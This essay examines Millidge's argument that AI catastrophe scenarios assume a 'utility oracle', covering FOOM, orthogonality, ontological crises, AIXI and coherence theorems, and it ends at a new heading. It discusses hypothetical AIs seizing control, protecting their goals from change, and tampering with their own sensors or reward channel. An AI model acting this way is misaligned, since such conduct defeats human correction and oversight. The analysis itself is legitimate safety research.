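# Does an unaligned AI have a true utility function? The utility-oracle assumption in arguments for AI catastrophe

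## The argument and the assumption inside it

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that a machine far more capable than people would probably cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, unless its makers first solve some hard technical problems. One classic argument for this makes two claims. The first is that the values engineers train into the machine will fail once its abilities outgrow its training, and the second is that the machine will still keep pursuing some goal of its own. In November 2022 Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, objected to the second claim. He argued that it holds only if the machine contains a "utility oracle", a built-in function that can give a consistent score to any state of the world, and he doubted that anyone could build one for a complicated goal.

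### Utility, reward and orthogonality

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might assign 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to on time and wet, 3 to late and dry, and 0 to late and wet. These numbers rank the outcomes, but she has to choose between a bicycle and a bus before she knows the weather or the traffic.

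When outcomes are uncertain, an action's *expected utility* is the average of the outcomes' scores, each weighted by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), where a is the action and the sum runs over every outcome o that might follow from it. Cycling always gets the commuter in on time, so with a 40 percent chance of rain its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. The bus keeps her dry but runs late three days in ten, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, and she cycles. If the chance of rain rises to 60 percent, cycling falls to 7.6 and she takes the bus, though her preferences have not changed.

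Economists devised this apparatus to describe how hyper-rational people behave, and *Utility Functions*, a guide for theorists of artificial general intelligence, proposes it as a model of superintelligent computers too. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as cognitively capable as humans, in the definition that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adopts.)

*Reward* comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It is a number produced after the system acts, and the training procedure uses it to strengthen or weaken whatever led to the action, much as a biscuit teaches a puppy to sit. A *value function* is a forecast of the reward still to come from a given situation. Similarly, a puppy may perk up at the sound of the cupboard door, before it gets a biscuit, because it has learned that biscuits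 tend to follow.

A *reward model* predicts the reward itself. It is like a trainee examiner who reads five hundred history essays that the chief examiner has already marked, until she can stand in for him by predicting the mark he would give a new one. Developers routinely use stand-ins of this general kind. A commenter on *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* describes how, in the training of current language models, a second language model reads a written specification of good behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution for its models, and bases the reward signal on its interpretation.

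Now the trainee has to mark a sonnet, which is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything she learned from. She can still give it a mark, and may feel quite sure of it, but the five hundred essays don't determine whether the chief would agree.

The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions; a very dim system, for instance, may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

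*Utility Functions* restates the thesis as the claim that raising an AGI's intelligence does not shrink the set of utility functions it could have. This replaces "final goal" with "utility function", a change that is easy to miss. Someone can have a final goal, such as being a good parent, without having a rule that scores every possible state of the world by how good a parent she is in it.

### Are these different things?

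Millidge mostly treats reward and utility as interchangeable. He reasons that for any finite utility function, one can design a reward function that represents the same preferences, and vice versa. He mentions that subtleties may arise over an infinite time horizon but sets them aside. He uses "value function" in its standard sense of long-term expected reward.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post thought that this conflated several distinct concepts. In the commenter's scheme, reward is a signal that pushes an agent's thinking one way or another during learning. Value is a forecast of future reward signals, which allows faster and better corrections than reward alone. A reward model predicts the reward signal directly. A goal is a part of a plan that the agent represents to itself and uses to guide its actions. Utility is a numerical encoding of certain kinds of preferences, which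 an observer can construct given certain kinds of decision procedure.

The commenter gives the example of a person who leaves a sweet alone because they think, "If I eat this, I will strengthen a bad habit." That person has a model of their own reward signal and uses it for something other than getting reward. So we can't conclude that an agent is after reward just because it has a reward model.

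The commenter also sorts these items by where they exist. The reward signal is in the world, a goal is part of the agent's model of the world, and a utility function is part of *our* model of the agent. We write down a utility function to summarise the trade-offs the agent makes, and how well the summary fits depends on how the agent makes decisions.

This last distinction matters most for the argument about catastrophe, because it separates two readings of the claim that an AI "has a utility function". The claim can mean that some single scoring rule would summarise the AI's choices, or that the AI contains a component that takes in a possible future and returns a number. Millidge means the second, but much of the traditional case for thinking that advanced AIs will be utility maximisers concerns the first.

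Even an AI's internal workings can leave its goal ambiguous. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, describes an agent that plans using a learned model of reward, while a separate routine keeps editing that model to bring it closer to the real reward signal. At any single moment, the planning part looks like a utility maximiser whose utility function is the reward model, but the whole system, including the editing routine, looks like a reward maximiser whose "utility function" is constantly revised. Both descriptions are right, and which one gives the AI's goal depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent and on whether the editing ever stops.

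Reinforcement learning researchers have raised a broader version of the same worry. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal, among the dogmas of their field, and ask whether it belongs in the foundations. Millidge's shortcut is narrower, and it is harmless for most of his purposes because he is asking where an agent's scores come from, which is much the same question whether the scores are called rewards or utilities. But it did lead him into one mistake. His standard case of an agent with a fixed utility function is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Another commenter pointed out, with some hedging, that AIXI receives reward through an input channel and learns to predict it, and so has no utility function.

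### FOOM

The argument belongs to a scenario called *FOOM*, a very fast rise in an AI's abilities driven by the AI improving itself. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes and dates to 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful about this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the published form of the paper, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

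The word "foom" comes from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held in blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected a gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built software tools in the 1960s to help itself build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never took over anything. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a single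 team cannot supply them however clever its central idea.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would be a different case. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky 2008) holds that at some point in its development an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and that its abilities then rise sharply until they near the limits of its hardware. He thought this rise, or FOOM, would seem fast to a human observer if it happened at all, but he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

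### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for catastrophe runs as follows.

1. The AI's abilities grow fast, and carry it into situations unlike those of its training.
2. The values that its makers meant to instil do not hold up in those situations.
3. The AI still has a utility function, which ranks whatever it meets there.
4. That function survives the changes that the AI makes to itself.
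5. The AI pursues the function competently, and most such functions make seizing control useful.

The conclusion is that a very capable AI takes control of the world to pursue a goal nobody chose. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Most of these premises have their own literature. Hanson objects to premise 1. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, are the best-known defenders of premise 2. Premise 4 is usually supported by what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, the idea that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Premise 5 draws on Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents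 are likely to adopt them. For example, money is useful both to a person who wants to write a novel and to one who wants to sail round the world.

Premise 3 has had less attention, but the later steps depend on it. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to protect its final goals, and instrumental convergence describes what an agent will do to achieve its goal, whatever that is. Both presuppose that the agent has a goal. The orthogonality thesis does not establish this, because it implies only that a brilliant machine could have a bizarre goal, while premise 3 is the claim that the machine we actually get will have a definite goal, one that still ranks outcomes in situations its training did not cover.

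### Where Millidge finds the oracle

Millidge published his objection on his blog on 26 November 2022. It also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, under the title "AGI will have learnt utility functions". He was responding to a debate in the AI safety community over whether advanced AIs would be "wrapper minds", agents whose abilities all serve one fixed goal.

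He begins by writing such an agent as a few lines of schematic code. The program takes in an observation and updates its estimate of the state of the world. It generates every plan available to it and uses a model of the world to simulate where each one leads. It then scores each simulated future with a utility function and executes the plan with the highest score. The part of an agent that generates and chooses plans is its *planner*. The planner calls the utility function by name, but the code doesn't define that function.

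That blank is the utility oracle, which in Millidge's words "can assign a consistent utility value to arbitrary world-states". The agent has it from the beginning. He thinks designing one for a specific, complex goal in the outside world is extremely difficult or impossible, though he says he cannot prove it. Board games are the exception, because their rules define both what can happen and what counts as winning.

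He expects real AIs to have a *learned utility function* instead. He writes it uθ(x), where x is a state of the world and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts until the function's scores fit the examples. The trainee examiner's marking works like such a function. She has evidence for how to mark history essays, but has to extrapolate to mark the sonnet.

He then finds two assumptions in the argument for catastrophe. The first (premise 2), which he calls explicit, is that the utility function we try to give the AI will fail to generalise in a FOOM, either because the AI grows or because it meets situations out of distribution. The second (premise 3), which he calls implicit, is that "some kind of true utility function that an unaligned AI will follow" does generalise, and does so without limit. He says that this second assumption relies on a utility oracle.

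Millidge objects that the usual argument treats two goals differently. It assumes that the goal the designers wanted breaks down far from the training data and that the AI's own goal does not. If both are functions learned by similar networks through similar training, he sees no reason for the difference. He expects a learned utility function to generalise about as far as the AI's other abilities do, and he thinks that an AI pushed well beyond that range might become incoherent. He does not conclude that we are safe, since he grants that a learned function can pick up the wrong lesson from its examples or drift with experience, and that an agent with a mangled utility function could still conceivably take over.

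The argument above is Millidge's reconstruction. He calls the assumption implicit and names no author who asserts premise 3 in the form he attacks. But fourteen years earlier, a reader commenting on *What I Think, If Not Why* described the same agent, including the oracle. The reader defended the possibility of a superintelligence with a stable top goal by dividing it into two parts, one that evaluates possible states of the world "according to some exact formula or criterion" and one that works out how to score highly. What Yudkowsky himself meant by a utility function was less clear, at least to some of the people who argued with him. In a transcribed conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo lists this among the questions he would like to pursue.

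Yudkowsky's own 2008 account does not fit the definition of an oracle very well. In his default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that starts to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more able on the whole but may also shift its values. Its values "freeze (forever)" only when it has become clever enough to improve itself with guarantees. The argument therefore requires the AI to have a utility function only at the end of this process, regardless of how the AI acquired it or how little it resembles what the system started with.

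Defenders can also question the asymmetry. Premise 2 is that the AI's values fail to *match a target*, namely what the designers meant. Premise 3 requires only that the AI *extend a goal* by reaching some verdict in new situations, and that verdict doesn't have to meet any outside standard. The trainee's mark for the sonnet may be very different from the chief examiner's, but she could still use her marks to rank a pile of sonnets. An early commenter on Millidge's post replied roughly that a broken utility function would probably collapse into a preference for something we never intended, and that an agent can pursue an unintended preference consistently.

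Defenders of the argument can give up a fair amount of what Millidge attributes to them, including the requirement that the utility function exist from the start and any suggestion that it is correct by some standard. But they still need its evaluations to be consistent enough, across whatever futures the planner considers, to guide a long and difficult course of action. If the evaluations changed with irrelevant details of how a future was presented, the function would still produce scores, but nobody could tell from them what kind of future the AI was aiming for.

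## What a utility oracle would have to do

### The planning loop

Suppose a machine built to Millidge's schematic design runs a small workshop to make paperclips. First, it observes through a camera that the wire bin is nearly empty. It then updates its *state*, its running estimate of the world, by combining the new image with its previous estimate, and calculates that two hours' worth of wire is left. Next, it generates plans, such as carrying on as before, ordering more wire, or melting down the office chairs. Its world model simulates each plan and returns a *trajectory*, a predicted course of events. The machine scores every trajectory, carries out the plan whose trajectory scored highest, and checks the camera again.

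To make the machine produce staples instead of paperclips, or look after the office chairs, an engineer would have to change only the scoring line. Millidge notes that in a design like this, any planner can be combined with any utility function as long as their inputs and outputs are compatible, and he regards this as essentially the orthogonality thesis. But the design also requires the whole goal to fit into one line of code, which he leaves blank.

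A utility oracle would have to score every future the planner proposes. It would have to do so consistently, within the machine's limits on time and computing power, and keep working when the machine's model of the world changes.

Scoring everything is hard because a capable planner will come up with futures that no engineer considered. (Decision theorists make a related assumption about preferences, the completeness axiom.) The oracle doesn't quite have to score everything, though. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) points out that an agent can maximise a function without computing it in full, because it only needs to know how the score changes with the things its actions affect. The workshop machine can decide whether to order wire without counting the paperclips in Australia. But the more the machine can affect, the more of the function it has to compute, and in a FOOM its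 plans might affect nearly everything.

A function that returns numbers can't produce circular preferences within a single comparison, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. But the function might still be inconsistent over time. If it gave the same future 80 points in the morning and 60 in the afternoon, a machine with a ten-year plan could keep abandoning it halfway.

Even a complete and consistent utility function can leave an agent without a best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an environment that rewards an agent only the first time it takes a certain action, giving 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Every possible history has a definite score, but the agent can always do better by waiting one more step,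 and it gets nothing if it waits forever. A paperclip maximiser would have the same problem if it could always get more clips by spending another year building factories before making any. The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its score to any desired precision.

Scoring every trajectory would also take a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ trajectories, and scoring a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Practical planners score a small sample instead. But scoring even one trajectory may be a problem, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Save the Princess* observed. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent never has the world's true state to feed into its utility function. It has only approximations,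 which it selected because they predict its sensory input well, and an approximation might do that but still leave out something the goal depends on.

### Counting paperclips

Millidge illustrates the difficulty by trying to design an oracle for a paperclip maximiser. The goal is easy to state. The agent wants as many paperclips as possible in the far future of the *light cone*, the whole region of space and time that it could ever affect. The function's output is just a count, but its input is harder to choose. He sees two options, the agent's observations and the agent's own estimate of the state of the world.

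If the function takes in observations, its designers need to know what a light cone full of paperclips looks like, and they probably don't. A function that counts the paperclips in view gives a full warehouse a score of zero once the machine turns away. The machine therefore scores best by keeping its camera on the paperclips it has, and it loses points for looking away, even to make more. A function written for the original sensors may also return nonsense if the machine fits a sharper camera, adds radar, or switches a sensor off for maintenance.

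A designer might try to keep the machine from just staring at paperclips by giving the utility function the whole history of observations, so that clips seen yesterday still count today. The function would then need rules for inferring from old images what exists now, since clips rust and people take them. Those rules would amount to a model of the world, which is the other option for the function's input.

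An agent may also be able to tamper with its observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensor readings with any others. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might tape a photograph of a full warehouse over its camera lens. Suppose that the box guarantees the maximum reward of 1 per step, while honest work averages 0.8 if the box exists. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, then seeking the box is worth at least p, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). The agent therefore prefers the box once p passes about 0.83, and it can push p towards 1 by exploring. Hibbard cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

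His remedy is to score the agent's model of the world instead. He gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight and silent as he wrote. Based on his mental model, he was confident they were in the kitchen, believed they were resting, and so judged that they were reasonably happy. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that scores its own estimate of the world can leave the warehouse and still count the paperclips inside.

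Such an agent can also have a reason to keep its sensors accurate. Hibbard describes a toy world of three on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 percent chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can feed itself fake readings, but it would then lose track of the pattern at the next break and guess less accurately, so it doesn't. This is an example, not a general proof. Hibbard adds that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to observe it.

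Millidge agrees that scoring the agent's internal state restores object permanence and makes the function less dependent on particular sensors. But the agent's concepts may change as it learns, and a fixed function will then no longer fit them. Even if the concepts settled, the people writing the function at the start would have to know how a future superintelligence represents paperclips internally, which he thinks is probably impossible to get right in every detail.

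Hibbard has a partial answer to this. The designer of his toy agent does not know which variable in the learned model will represent the unseen one, so the designer specifies it by description, as the variable that the agent does not observe. Once the agent has learned its model, a matching procedure finds the variable that fits. Hibbard expects designers to be able to do something similar in the physical world, where a goal about John Smith's health might identify him by name, address and photographs. But he accepts that a description may match nothing in the model, or several things, and he assumes that a matching procedure exists without supplying one. A description of a paperclip would easily match the ones in a desk drawer, but whether it matched a loop of wire a thousand atoms long could depend on the procedure, which would then determine part of the goal.

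### Ontological crises

AI researchers call the set of states and objects that an agent uses to model its environment its *ontology*. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asks what happens to an agent's goal when it replaces its ontology with a better one. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, so it is no longer obvious how to score outcomes against the goal. The agent has to resolve this *ontological crisis* before it can plan.

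De Blanc proposes to translate each new state back into the old ontology and score it there. The translation φ can be uncertain, so it gives each new state n a probability φ(o | n) of corresponding to each old state o. The utility of n is then the average of the old utilities weighted by these probabilities, U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o).

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how their states are labelled. So he introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, and adjusts both maps so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. To check a pair of maps, one translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of some action, and translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should match the new model's own. The models should also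 agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures the disagreements with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps with the lowest total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers there are five. The best result of ten searches matched the end cells and their neighbors with their old counterparts, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated function therefore gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, which is what most people would expect.

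The translation is harder to justify for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the new middle cell. The 0.5 comes from the fitting procedure, not from anyone's decision that the middle cell is half as good, and it extends the goal to a case that the goal never covered.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite list of states, becomes intractable for large ones, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change. He suggests that programmers could write a utility function for one ontology and have software translate it into many others before turning the agent on, which would give the agent a complete utility function. This would be close to an oracle, but only for the ontologies the programmers had included. He also raises the possibility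 of giving the agent utilities for some states and letting it generalise to the rest, which would be a learned utility function in Millidge's terms.

### The pointers problem

While de Blanc's agent has to carry its own goal from one model to another, Wentworth considers how to carry a person's values into a machine. He starts by noting that people mostly care about *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. A parent wants her child to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. She may also care about the happiness of people she will never meet or hear about.

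But latent variables are part of someone's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person doesn't merely want to *think* that the ghosts are happy, so an AI couldn't satisfy the person by faking evidence of happy ghosts. Yet if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do. The *pointers problem* is to find which things in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and to say what "correspond" means here. Wentworth thinks the AI has two bad options. If it adopts the person's world model, its predictions may be poor, and if it uses a better one, the things the person values may not appear in it.

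Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't reliably reveal what they value, because they can judge only what they are shown. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures do include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

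Some concepts are easier to translate than "ghost". Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tells you something about the others. Depression is a case in between, which Abram Demski (2021) discusses in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. We talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled each phenomenon separately might be very good at treating people and still have no variable for depression to reduce. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and he would like an AI to fail gracefully when there isn't one. He suggests that the AI use whatever models people would trust, by their own standards, to keep track of what they care about. For example, a patient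 can believe that a distinguished psychiatrist judges her depression better than she does.

Millidge lists the pointers problem among the difficulties of giving an AI any utility function, not just one that people would want. This seems too broad. Wentworth's problem is about matching a particular person's values, which the machine could get wrong. An unaligned AI doesn't have to match anyone else's concept of a paperclip. When its concepts change, it needs some way to apply its old goal to its new picture of the world, and half a point for the middle cell might be good enough.

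### Writing the goal in human concepts

A programmer who can't predict the AI's concepts might write the utility function in human concepts and add a mapping from the AI's concepts to the human ones. An internal state s would then score u(m(s)), where m translates the state into human terms and u scores the translation. The programmer writes u by hand, so "paperclip" means what people mean by it, and nobody has to know in advance how the AI will represent paperclips.

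Millidge replies in a footnote that this only moves the learning into m. If the AI learns m from examples, such as internal states paired with rewards, then u(m(s)) is a learned utility function with an extra part, and a mistake in m produces a wrong score however good u is. He allows that the extra part might help, since designers could penalise mappings that give inconsistent results and, if they trusted u everywhere, could use it to generate more training examples.

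More recent work has clarified what a correct mapping would be. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines one kind, a linear function that turns one model's representation of its ontology exactly into the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) identify conditions under which an agent can be sure that a concept will translate. For example, if a tank of gas has settled to an even temperature, either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, neither chunk gives any more information about the other. They call a latent variable *natural* if it has both of these properties.

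Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about the two chunks, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain how the chunks are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's variables, whatever those are, if and only if it is natural. An approximate version holds when the conditions hold approximately. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might therefore survive its crisis. Its new model would no longer contain atoms, but the agent could still recover the temperature from it.

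This weakens Millidge's claim that the programmers would have to understand a superintelligence's internal representations in advance. For some concepts, the programmers could know that a translation exists without knowing what the AI's model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that people and neural networks already share many concepts. But natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem applies only where both models make the same predictions. Somebody still has to find the translation, and if a machine finds it by learning from examples, Millidge's reply still applies. A count of all the paperclips in the far future would also depend on many borderline objects, for which there may be no natural latent.

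### Chess and Go

None of these difficulties with concepts arise in chess and Go, because the rules never change and a few lines of code can check who has won. Hidden information adds little difficulty, since a poker program can average the known payoffs over the hands its opponent might hold.

A game-playing program still has to approximate, because when it looks ahead from the middle of a game it seldom reaches the end, so it must judge unfinished positions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used a formula people built by hand from piece counts and some more qualitative features of the position. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used a *value network*, a neural network trained to estimate how good a position was. Millidge points out that this network is not an oracle, since it only approximates the true value of a position and nothing guarantees that its estimates are consistent.

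He describes this as another case of lacking a utility oracle, but that blurs the distinction between a utility function and a value function. The rules already give these programs an exact score for every finished game, and the programs lack only an exact value function, which would forecast that score from earlier positions. Errors in their forecasts eventually show up in the results of games. If AlphaGo overrates a position, it may lose the game, and its developers can train it on the loss. But a paperclip maximiser with a faulty idea of what counts as a paperclip never reaches a final position where the rules supply the true count.

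Deep Blue and AlphaGo also offer some support to the other side, because both played at a very high level with imperfect evaluations. An agent can pursue a goal effectively without an exact score for every position it considers, as long as the errors in its scores are small enough, or hard enough for the planner to exploit, that its plans still lead towards the goal.

### AIXI and the reward channel

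Hutter's AIXI, Millidge's model case, does not have an oracle for world-states either. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a cycle in which AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and revises the weights as observations come in. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, though no computer could run this procedure exactly.

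The commenter who corrected Millidge was right about the reward channel. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the theory, presents AIXI as a solution for cases where nobody knows the utility function or the environment in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is initially uncertain about the reward function and so has a reason to explore. Wyeth and Hutter state that AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal.

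Whether AIXI therefore has "no utility function", as the commenter put it, depends partly on definitions. In Hibbard's notation it has one, which maps the history of actions and observations to the latest reward. But that is not a function of world-states, and it would be hard to give AIXI one. Its hypotheses are programs that may each represent the world differently, so they need not share a variable for the number of paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history. This allows many more goals, but the function still takes only the agent's actions and observations as input.

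The correction doesn't affect Millidge's schematic agent, whose code calls a utility function whatever the design is named, and the commenter agreed that it did not detract from the post. If anything, it helps Millidge's argument, because AIXI receives its scores from outside and so doesn't prove that even an idealised agent can score arbitrary world-states.

But AIXI also shows how an agent could have a definite goal without any such oracle. De Blanc observed that it avoids ontological crises because its reward channel stays the same however much its beliefs about the world change. He found this unsatisfactory, since the reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) objected that AIXI would, given the chance, hack its input channel to observe only good things. Both objections concern a failure to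 match a target, and neither gives much reason to worry less about catastrophe. Wyeth and Hutter consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

AIXI's goal stays definite because its mathematical definition fixes the reward channel. In a real machine, the reward channel would be hardware or software, and a machine that improves itself might rebuild it. The machine would then have to work out which of its new signals, if any, counted as the old reward, just as the paperclip counter would have to work out what to do with a new camera.

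## Whether rationality guarantees a utility function

A defender of premise 3 might argue that a very capable AI's choices must fit some utility function, whether or not anyone built one into it, because an agent that chooses inconsistently wastes money, time or materials, and a very capable agent wouldn't keep doing that. AI safety researchers call this a *coherence argument*. An agent is *coherent* if its choices are consistent enough for one utility function to describe them all. If the argument works, premise 3 doesn't need a utility oracle, because competence alone would give the AI a definite goal.

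### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Coherence arguments usually start from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. The commuter's bicycle ride, for instance, is a lottery with a 60 percent chance of arriving on time and dry and a 40 percent chance of arriving on time and wet. The theorem states that an agent's preferences among lotteries match the expected utilities of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

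1. *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any third lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
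4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee satisfies independence if she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Someone who won't accept any risk of death, however tiny, for a slightly better dinner violates continuity.

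If an agent satisfies the axioms, an observer can work out its utilities from its choices. The observer gives the commuter's best outcome (on time and dry) a 10 and her worst (late and wet) a 0, then asks her what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as certainly arriving on time and wet. If she says 60 percent, that outcome gets a 6, and if she says 30 percent for late and dry, that gets a 3. The numbers summarise her preferences, and she need not have used them to make her choices.

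The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. If u fits the agent's preferences, another function v fits them if and only if v = a × u + b, where a is positive. Doubling all the commuter's utilities and adding 5 changes the expected utility of cycling from 8.4 to 21.8 and that of the bus from 7.9 to 20.8, so she still cycles. But lowering only "on time and wet" from 6 to 4 would reduce the expected utility of cycling to 7.6, and she would take the bus, even though the four outcomes stay in the same order. So if an AI satisfied all four axioms, its preferences would fix a single utility function apart from the choice of scale, and that function would be a good candidate for its true utility function.

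But the theorem gives no reason to expect that an AI will satisfy the axioms. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the theorem makes no reference to exploitation. Defenders of premise 3 need a separate argument that an AI will satisfy the axioms.

### A money pump

Suppose a program rents warehouses for a company. It compares them on rent, distance and size, and prefers whichever of two warehouses is better on at least two of these. Warehouse A has the lowest rent, followed by B and then C. B is the nearest, followed by C and then A. C is the largest, followed by A and then B. The program therefore prefers A to B (on rent and size), B to C (on rent and distance), and C to A (on distance and size).

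The program rents C and will pay a dollar to move to a warehouse it prefers. A broker offers it B for a dollar, then A for another dollar, then C for a third. It accepts each offer and ends up back in C, three dollars poorer. The broker can start again, and after a hundred rounds the company has lost $300. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

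The coherence argument generalises from cases like this. The first premise in Thornley's version is that an agent is liable to choose *dominated strategies* unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AIs won't choose dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will be representable as maximising expected utility. Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities.

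The warehouse pump supports only one of the four axioms, transitivity. A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each axiom, but as Thornley notes, the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of coherence arguments, uses the term "coherence theorem" broadly, for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour can be viewed as having some kind of consistency. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't really a coherence theorem, because it assumes that the agent already knows the objective probabilities. The commenter prefers results that derive the probabilities too, such as Dutch book theorems and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.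 Dutch book theorems show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, and Wald's theorem links undominated policies to expected utility maximisation.

Thornley replies that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, and that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. If he is right, the argument that rationality guarantees a utility function still depends on completeness.

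### Preferences with gaps

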